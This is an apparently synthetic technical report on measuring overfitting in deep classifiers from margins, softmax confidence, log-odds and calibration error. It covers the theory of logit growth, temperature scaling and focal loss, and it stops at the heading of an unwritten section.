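# Measuring Overfitting in Deep Networks from Margins, Softmax Confidence and Logits

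## What overfitting means and what a classifier's outputs contain

Overfitting is the tendency of a machine-learning model to fit its training data more closely than it fits new data from the same source. In deep neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and cars, it usually appears as a difference in accuracy. For example, a network may label every training photograph correctly but only four in five new ones. Accuracy depends only on whether the top-scoring class is correct, but the network's output contains a score for every class, and these scores tend to differ between training examples and new ones. Researchers have used them to measure overfitting, to predict test accuracy when there is no test data, and to test whether a network has memorized a particular example. The overall size of the scores can change without changing any prediction, which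 complicates all of these uses.

### Logits, softmax and margins

A logit is the raw score that a network gives to a class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e, the base of the natural logarithm, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If a network's logits for a photograph are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, and the softmax values are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

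Confidence is the largest softmax value, here 0.936. It belongs to the class that the network predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. It equals minus the sum, over all classes, of each softmax value times its natural logarithm. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), when the classes share it equally. Here it is 0.274. Computing confidence or entropy doesn't require knowing the correct class.

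Other quantities depend on the label. The true-class probability is the softmax value of the labelled class. Log loss, which many papers call cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The output margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the network is right. The table gives these values for the same photograph under two possible labels.

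| Quantity | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Entropy | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| True-class probability | 0.936 | 0.047 |
| Output margin | 3 | −3 |
| Log loss | 0.066 | 3.066 |
| Log-odds of the true class | 2.687 | −3.018 |

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) defines the margin in this way, from the labelled class. Some works use the predicted class instead. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) defines the margin as the top logit minus the runner-up. This margin is never negative, so it does not show whether the prediction was correct. The two definitions give the same values on a training set that the network classifies perfectly, but they differ on every test example it misclassifies.

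Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax values, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling the logits in the example to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997 and the margin from 3 to 6, but the prediction is still "cat".

### The log-odds identity

The last row of the table links probabilities to logits. Write t for the logit of the labelled class, p for its probability, and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Softmax then gives

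p = eᵗ / (eᵗ + S)  and  1 − p = S / (eᵗ + S).

Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels the denominators and leaves p/(1 − p) = eᵗ/S. Taking logarithms gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = t − log S.

The left side is the log-odds of the true class. The term log S is the log-sum-exp of the other logits, a smooth approximation of their maximum. In the example, S is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, its logarithm is 2.313, and the log-odds are 5 − 2.313 = 2.687.

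The margin subtracts the largest rival logit where the log-odds subtract the log-sum-exp of all the rivals, so the two differ only by what the weaker rivals add to S. If m is the largest rival logit and r stands for each remaining one, then

log-odds = margin − log(1 + the sum of all e^(r − m)).

When one rival dominates, every r is far below m, so the exponentials are tiny and the correction is close to zero. For example, lowering the "car" logit from 1 to −3 brings the log-odds to 2.993, while the margin is 3. When "dog" and "car" tie at 2, the log-odds drop to 2.307. The correction is largest when all rivals tie. It then equals the logarithm of the number of rivals, which is 0.69 for three classes, 2.2 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand.

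Log loss is also a function of the log-odds, log(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Once the log-odds are large, the loss is close to zero and barely changes, while the log-odds and the margin continue to vary. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence exceeds 0.99999, but the top logit's lead over the runner-up ranges from 3.9 at the 10th percentile to 21.0 at the 90th. A histogram of confidences would put most of that range in a single bar. If the runner-up has nearly all the remaining probability, a lead of 3.9 leaves about 2% for all the classes below the top one, and a lead of 21 leaves less than a billionth.

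The log-odds also behave better statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which studied how to tell whether an example was in a model's training set, compared several scores for one example across many trained networks. Confidences clustered near 0 or 1, log losses were skewed, and only the log-odds roughly followed a bell curve. The margin performed about as well as the log-odds, as the identity suggests, and the study recommends it wherever logits are available because it is simpler to compute. When the log-odds are computed from probabilities in single-precision arithmetic, a probability p within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one rounds to exactly one, and log(1 − p) becomes infinite. Summing the probabilities of the other classes, instead of subtracting p from one, avoids this problem. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes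 the log-odds as a standard score.

### Three things called overfitting

Overfitting most commonly means a gap between training and test accuracy. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) call this difference the generalization gap in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, and this report uses the term the same way.

Overfitting can also mean a gap in log loss, the mean loss on test examples minus the mean on training examples. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026), a study of image generators, uses "generalization gap" for the difference in loss, so readers comparing papers have to check which gap an author means. Overfitting can also be defined by how accuracy or loss changes during training. The textbook definition in *Forget Me Not* (2025) requires test accuracy to fall while training accuracy rises. In the usual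 diagnosis, as *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) describes it, the loss on held-out validation data starts to rise while the training loss is still falling.

Overfitting can also mean memorizing single examples. A network has memorized an example if it classifies that example correctly only because the example was in the training set. The memorization score measures how much more often networks classify an example correctly when it is in the training set than when it is left out.

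The gap in loss between training and test data can change while the gap in accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies ten training photographs correctly, each with a logit of 5 for the labelled class and 2 and 1 for the others. It produces the same three logits on ten test photographs, but one of them is labelled with the class whose logit is 2. Training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 90%. The mean log loss is 0.066 in training and 0.366 in testing, a gap of 0.30. Doubling every logit changes no predictions, so the accuracy gap remains 10 points. But the loss on the misclassified photograph rises from 3.07 to 6.00 and the other losses fall almost to zero, so the loss gap doubles to 0.60.

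Real training runs show the same pattern. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss reached its low around epochs 4 to 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then rose to 1.1255, which indicates marked overfitting. The overfitting was much less visible in validation accuracy, which fell only from 74.77% to 73.60% between epochs 6 and 9, while training loss fell by more than 60%.

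A network can memorize training examples even when its accuracy and loss are the same on the training and test sets. Suppose ten of 1,000 training photographs have wrong labels, and a network fits all 1,000 labels and also classifies every correctly labelled test photograph correctly. Both accuracies are 100%, and the losses are also equal if the logits follow the same pattern on both sets. But a network trained without one of the ten mislabelled photographs would very probably predict its correct class instead of the wrong label, so all ten have memorization scores near one.

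Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, ran a similar experiment. Their training set held 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles that they labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked test error on new cats and dogs, along with errors on the training automobiles. In small or shallow networks, test error eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. In larger, deeper networks it barely rose, and test performance was best after the network had fitted every random label. The pattern also held when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead, so it does not depend on automobiles being easy to tell apart from the animals.

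The accuracy gap is also a poor measure of how exposed individual training examples are. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reports that CIFAR-10 networks with identical accuracy gaps can differ a hundredfold in how vulnerable they are to an attacker trying to identify training examples. The meaning of "memorization" is also unsettled. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a network can learn random labels attached to its training images, and finds no correlation between that ability and the memorization score. Its explanation is that the score measures generalization, specifically whether the rest of the training set is enough to classify an example.

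A perfect fit to the training labels, called interpolation, doesn't have to be harmful either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that any network that interpolates noisy labels must have a gap between training and test accuracy. If even the best possible classifier would disagree with 5% of the labels, a network with zero training error must have a gap of at least 5 points, however much data it trains on. A 5-point gap would therefore be compatible with the best possible test accuracy.

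### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) brought these questions to the fore with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every training image with a random class, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then kept the random labels fixed and trained standard networks on them with unchanged settings. They did the same with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The results below come from runs without regularization, meaning no weight decay, data augmentation or other common methods for reducing overfitting.

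| Network and data | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% | 89.96 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.73 |
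| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95.09 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for new images. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.65 million. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary training finds them.

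The two small Inception rows have the same architecture, number of weights, optimizer and training accuracy, but their generalization gaps are 14 and 90 points, so these properties cannot be used to measure overfitting. Training loss cannot be used either, because it approaches zero with both kinds of label. Jiang and colleagues concluded that losses such as cross-entropy cannot predict the generalization gap.

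Raw margins on the training set are also weak evidence of learning. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels and found similar margin distributions. The distributions differed only for normalized margins, which are divided by a measure of the network's scale so that rescaling the weights doesn't change them. High confidence on unseen images is weak evidence too. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. As training went on, the networks became increasingly confident on test images, but their test accuracy stayed near chance and their predictions diverged from one another.

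### What each measurement needs

Which of these quantities a person can compute depends on what that person holds besides the network's outputs.

| Measurement | Training data | Test data | Model weights | Other trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss or accuracy | labelled | none | no | none |
| Gap in accuracy or log loss | labelled | labelled | no | none |
| Confidence and entropy on new inputs | none | unlabelled | no | none |
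| Normalized margins on the training set | labelled | none | yes | none |
| Margin, log-odds or loss of one example | that example and its label | none | no | none |
| Memorization score | labelled | none | no | often thousands |
| Comparison with reference models | the example, its label and similar data | none | no | tens to hundreds |

A reference model is an extra model trained with or without a given example to show what outputs to expect in each case. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* used 256 of them for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet. It reports a training time of six minutes for a CIFAR-10 network, so training 256 takes about 26 hours. Memorization scores require far more computation. The published scores for CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, are based on 4,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data, according to *Generalization in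 Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026). Normalized margins require only the network being measured, but converting them into a predicted gap in percentage points also requires a pool of networks whose gaps are already known.

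## Why logits keep growing after every training example is classified correctly

When a network is trained with log loss, its logits can keep growing long after it classifies every training example correctly, because larger logits still lower the loss. This growth also raises confidence on new examples, including those the network gets wrong, so test loss can rise while accuracy holds steady or improves. Researchers have worked out the exact theory for linear classifiers, and much of it also applies to deep networks.

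### No finite minimum

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a weighted sum of the input values, written w·x, and the sign of the sum decides the class. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y(w·x) and its log loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin, which is almost always possible when there are more weights than examples.

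Doubling a set of weights that separates the data doubles every margin and so lowers the loss on every example. For an example with a margin of 3, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.0025, and a second doubling brings it to 0.000006. The total loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it. With squared error, by contrast, the loss rises again when logits overshoot their targets.

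Training usually uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit on separable data. Moving the weights in any separating direction increases every margin, so the loss always slopes downward in that direction and the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, which can happen only if the weights go to infinity.

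### The speed and direction of growth

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes the weights after t steps:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the direction of the largest-margin separator, the boundary whose nearest training examples are as far away as possible. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough.

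The proof depends on how much each example contributes to the gradient. Once margins are large, this contribution is proportional to e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to about 485 million. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, therefore come to determine every step, and the weight vector approaches a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. A separator has the largest margin exactly when its weight vector has this form.

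The growth is logarithmic because of how the steps shrink. If the smallest margin after t steps is log t, the gradient is proportional to e^(−log t), which is 1/t. Steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/t add up to about log t.

The training loss also falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but log t only doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, so the error in direction falls by only about half. Further training can therefore still improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny.

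### Rising validation loss with improving accuracy

The largest-margin separator ŵ classifies every training example correctly, but it usually gets some new examples wrong. Suppose it misclassifies one validation example with a margin of −a. After t steps, the example's margin is about −a log t, and its loss, log(1 + e^(a log t)), is close to a log t. Losses on the examples that ŵ classifies correctly go to zero and cannot offset this growth, so a single misclassified example makes the validation loss grow without limit, like log t. The direction of the weights is still improving, though, so predictions on other validation examples can change from wrong to right.

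Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization.

| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
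| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 points. The weight norm grew roughly logarithmically, by 6.3 between epochs 200 and 2,000 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000. However, the theorem does not explain all of the results in the table. Validation loss had already reached 0.77 by epoch 200, when the network still misclassified 0.6% of its training examples. Most of the improvement in validation error also came before epoch 400.

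A larger version of the earlier ten-photograph example isolates the effect of logit scale. The network now classifies 95 of 100 test items correctly. Every item still has the logits 5, 2 and 1, and the correct class for the five misclassified items is the one with logit 2.

| Logits | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss on each correct item | Loss on each wrong item | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
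| 5, 2, 1 | 95% | 0.936 | 0.066 | 3.066 | 0.216 |
| 10, 4, 2 | 95% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 6.003 | 0.303 |
| 20, 8, 4 | 95% | 0.99999 | 0.000006 | 12.000 | 0.600 |

The first doubling lowers the combined loss of the 95 correct items by 6.0 and raises the combined loss of the five wrong items by 14.7. After that, the correct items have almost no loss left, so the second doubling nearly doubles the mean loss. In a real network, splitting the test loss by correct and incorrect predictions shows how much of a rise comes from the incorrect ones.

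Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using validation error, and not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. But a rising validation loss isn't always harmless. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with noisy labels and more weights than examples. They proved that training to convergence makes the expected log loss on new data infinite, while stopping at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the dataset grows. (Their proof picks the stopping time using knowledge of the true weights, which nobody has in practice.)

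Accuracy can also fall. For a broad class of these problems, any interpolating classifier needs exponentially many examples to approach the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, both log loss and error on new data increased once the classifier interpolated its training set. Validation loss alone is not enough to distinguish this case from the one in the CIFAR-10 table.

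### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the overall scale of the logits by dividing them all by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. The network's weights stay fixed, and T is the value that minimizes log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly over the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it on the top class.

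In the 100-item example, the best temperature is 0.905 for the original logits and 1.81 for the doubled ones. Dividing each set of logits by its temperature gives the same values, so the mean log loss is 0.213 in both cases. The first temperature is below 1 because the original confidence of 0.936 was slightly below the accuracy of 95%.

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. It divides every margin by the same positive number, which preserves the sign of each margin and the ranking of examples by margin. The ranking by confidence can change if there are three or more classes. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.909, and logits of 2.5, 0 and −10 give 0.924. Doubling the logits raises the first confidence to 0.995 and the second to 0.993, which reverses their ranking.

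Guo and colleagues measured the result with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Scaling the logits reduced this error from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet. When they instead fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, which is good evidence that most of the miscalibration in these networks came from the overall scale of the logits.

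Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved several elementary properties of the method:

- Log loss on the held-out data is a convex function of 1/T, and it has a single minimum if the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If there are no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, just as training loss does on separable data. A held-out set that is too small can therefore make overconfidence worse, and one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.
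- At the best temperature, the mean log loss on the held-out data equals the mean entropy of the scaled predictions.
- Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a prediction.
- The method does not require logits, because the logarithms of the softmax values give the same result.
- It is the only linear rescaling that never changes a prediction. Any other linear transformation of the logits with this property produces the same probabilities as some temperature.

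Temperature scaling can also help decide when to stop training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) divide validation loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the output probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimized neither. They instead choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, which gave lower test loss across several kinds of network and data.

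### What carries over to deep networks

The full theorem, including convergence to the largest-margin separator, holds for linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues also proved a multiclass version for almost every separable dataset. Their result for deep networks is much narrower. It applies when gradient descent trains only one layer, the training loss goes to zero, and each unit eventually stays either on or off for each training example.

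Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which all layers train. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by c^L for some fixed L. Standard networks are homogeneous if they use ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, and have no bias terms (constants added in each layer). L is then the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, the weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). Outputs scale with the L-th power of the norm, so margins still grow like log t. Dividing the smallest margin by the L-th power of the norm gives a normalized margin, and a smoothed version of it never decreases.

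The guarantee about direction is weaker. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin, which ensure that the margin is the largest in a linear classifier but not in a deep network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent ends up with a smaller margin. For ReLU networks, their proof also assumes infinitely small steps.

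Many modern networks are not homogeneous, because they have bias terms or residual connections that add a layer's input to its output. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* described their behaviour as poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later proved the same growth rates for a broad class of nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with residual connections. The theorem covers two-class problems with an exponential loss and applies only after the training loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous.

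The separator that training approaches also depends on the optimizer. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, did not converge to the same separator as gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a family of related optimizers, a margin begins to increase once a homogeneous network reaches perfect training accuracy, but the definition of that margin depends on the optimizer.

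*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey et al., 2025) supports this mechanism with experiments on small networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates aligned closely with the direction that enlarges the logits without changing any prediction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means they are identical.

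Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can stop the growth. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) showed that under Adam with weight decay, the log-odds of the true class level off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that Adam adds when it divides by the gradient's size. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a predicted limit of 18.4, and a small network learning addition modulo 31 settled at 17.9. Without weight decay, the log-odds kept rising. In single precision, standard code rounds the loss to zero once the log-odds exceed about 16.6, before they reach the predicted limit. Barron and colleagues add that such large values are uncommon in large-scale training.

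Networks that stop training before they fit every label can be underconfident. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found this on CIFAR-100 after corrupting the training labels with 30% probability. Validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61, versus epoch 172 with clean labels, and training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. The network trained on clean labels was overconfident.

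## Comparing loss and confidence on training and test examples

A simple check for overfitting is to compare average log loss or confidence on training and test examples after every epoch. The difference in log loss is the loss gap introduced earlier. The confidence gap is the mean confidence on training examples minus the mean on test examples. Expected calibration error, another common measure, compares confidence with accuracy within a single set of examples. All three can change a lot while test accuracy stays the same or improves.

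### Expected calibration error

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, called bins, and sort the predictions into them by confidence. If bin m contains n_m of the n predictions, then

ECE = Σₘ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|.

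Suppose a network makes 100 test predictions. It has a confidence of 0.95 in 80 of them and gets 72 right (90%). It has a confidence of 0.60 in the other 20 and gets 13 right (65%). Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. Mean confidence is 0.88 and overall accuracy is 0.85, a difference of 0.03, because overconfidence in one bin partly cancels underconfidence in the other. The ECE is never smaller than this overall difference. It also has no sign, so the same value can mean overconfidence or underconfidence.

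Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. With equal-width bins, most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top few, so some researchers use bins with equal numbers of predictions instead. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also warn that estimates from finite samples can be strongly biased. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

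ECE on the training set is usually close to zero. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found this in networks of many architectures trained with log loss, even early in training when the networks still misclassified many training examples. If mean training confidence equals training accuracy, simple algebra gives

accuracy gap = confidence gap + (mean test confidence − test accuracy).

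Suppose training accuracy and confidence are both 100%, test accuracy is 90% and mean test confidence is 96%. The 10-point accuracy gap is the sum of a 4-point confidence gap and 6 points of overconfidence on the test set. If further training raises mean test confidence to 99.5% without changing any predictions, the confidence gap shrinks to half a point, but the accuracy gap is still 10 points. A small confidence gap is therefore weak evidence against overfitting.

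Carrell and colleagues followed this process in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks. Early on, test error was above 20%, but ECE was below 5% on both the training and test sets. As the network fitted its training set, training ECE fell to zero and test ECE rose toward the test error. When confidence is almost 1 on every test example, all predictions fall into the top bin, and the formula gives an ECE of about 1 minus the accuracy, which is the test error.

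Throughout training, the difference between test and training ECE also stayed below the difference between test and training error. Carrell and colleagues describe this as a pattern with exceptions. When it holds and training ECE is near zero, a high test ECE implies an accuracy gap at least as large. A large accuracy gap doesn't imply a high test ECE, because temperature scaling can lower the ECE without changing any predictions.

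### Falling test error with rising test loss

Guo and colleagues pointed out that a network can overfit in loss without overfitting in accuracy. They trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test loss and test error both dropped at epoch 250. Test loss then rose during the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%, or about 200 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

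Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, as described earlier. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that a network can become more confident in its existing mistakes while changing low-confidence mistakes into low-confidence correct answers. For example, if the true-class probability in a two-class problem rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on one test example and falls from 0.2 to 0.02 on another, accuracy on the two examples rises from 0% to 50%, but their mean log loss also rises, from 1.26 to 2.21.

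Guo and colleagues concluded that the network's gain in accuracy had made its probabilities worse. Their curves show only that the two changes happened together, and later experiments with other loss functions reached similar accuracy with much better probabilities. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, even where the extra size reduced test error. Increasing weight decay kept lowering ECE well past the point where accuracy stopped improving.

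### Separating correct and incorrect predictions

*Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (Salman and Liu, 2019) splits validation loss by whether the prediction was correct. For images of handwritten digits, loss fell on correctly classified examples and rose on misclassified ones.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and recorded log loss and entropy after every epoch, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

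Training loss generally fell throughout the run. Test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped, and so did test expected calibration error (ECE). The whole rise in test loss came from misclassified examples, since the loss on correctly classified ones continued to fall. Entropy fell in both groups, so the network was concentrating its probability on fewer classes and growing more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

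A few examples were enough to raise the mean test loss. The final network misclassified 4.95% of the test images, so the mean rises by 0.1 if the loss on those images alone rises by about 2 on average, which means dividing the true-class probability by more than seven. The network's ECE was 4.35%, close to its test error. Carrell and colleagues later also found ECE close to test error in other networks that fit their training sets.

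This kind of split needs care because the examples in each group change between epochs. If a network corrects its least confident mistakes, the mean loss on the remaining mistakes goes up even if no individual loss has risen. Regrouping can't raise the mean over all test examples, so the rise in that mean shows that some individual losses grew. Following only the examples that the network gets wrong at both epochs removes the effect of regrouping.

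### How focal loss changes the curves

Mukhoti and colleagues attributed the growing confidence to log loss, which continues to reward larger logits after the training predictions are correct. They replaced it with focal loss, which Lin and colleagues had introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images. If p is the true-class probability, focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where γ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary log loss. With γ = 3, the extra factor is 0.73 when p is 0.1 and only 0.001 when p is 0.9, so examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing.

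Training depends on the gradient of the loss. In the last layer, the gradient of focal loss equals the gradient of log loss multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

For γ = 3, this factor is about 1.29 at p = 0.1, close to 1 at p = 0.25 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Focal loss therefore produces larger gradients than log loss on examples with a very low true-class probability and much smaller gradients on the rest. Logits can still grow without limit on separable data, but they grow more slowly because the gradient near p = 1 is proportional to (1 − p)^(γ+1) instead of 1 − p. In a linear two-class model with a single training example, the margin then grows like (log t)/(γ + 1), which for γ = 3 is a quarter of the rate under log loss.

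Focal loss also favours predictions that spread probability more widely. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that focal loss is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels and the predictions, minus γ times the entropy of the predictions. When each example has a single correct label, that divergence equals log loss. The bound is lower when the predictions fit the labels closely and have high entropy.

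Three more CIFAR-10 networks used γ values of 1, 2 and 3. Test loss stayed low in all three, and the loss on misclassified examples rose much less after epoch 150 than it did with log loss. The networks were also less confident in their correct predictions, so their loss on correctly classified examples was higher. Their last-layer weights were initially larger than those of the network trained with log loss, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250.

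The table compares log loss with focal loss at γ = 3. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and SST is a set of film-review sentences that the network classifies as positive or negative. Here Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data.

| Network and data | Training loss | Test error | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
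| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | log loss | 4.95% | 4.35% | 2.5 | 1.35% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | focal loss | 5.25% | 1.48% | 1.1 | 1.42% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | log loss | 23.30% | 17.52% | 2.1 | 3.42% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | focal loss | 22.75% | 5.13% | 1.1 | 1.97% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | log loss | 49.81% | 15.32% | 1.4 | 5.48% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | focal loss | 49.69% | 1.87% | 1.0 | 1.87% |
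| Tree-LSTM, SST | log loss | 12.85% | 7.37% | 1.8 | 2.62% |
| Tree-LSTM, SST | focal loss | 12.19% | 16.05% | 0.5 | 1.78% |

Test error differs by less than one point in every pair, but the ECE differs by a factor of two to eight. A network can therefore be accurate without being badly overconfident. Focal loss didn't improve calibration for the SST network. It made the network underconfident, which is why its best temperature is below 1.

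Early stopping was a poorer remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE for the network trained with log loss, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher.

### Confidence in wrong predictions

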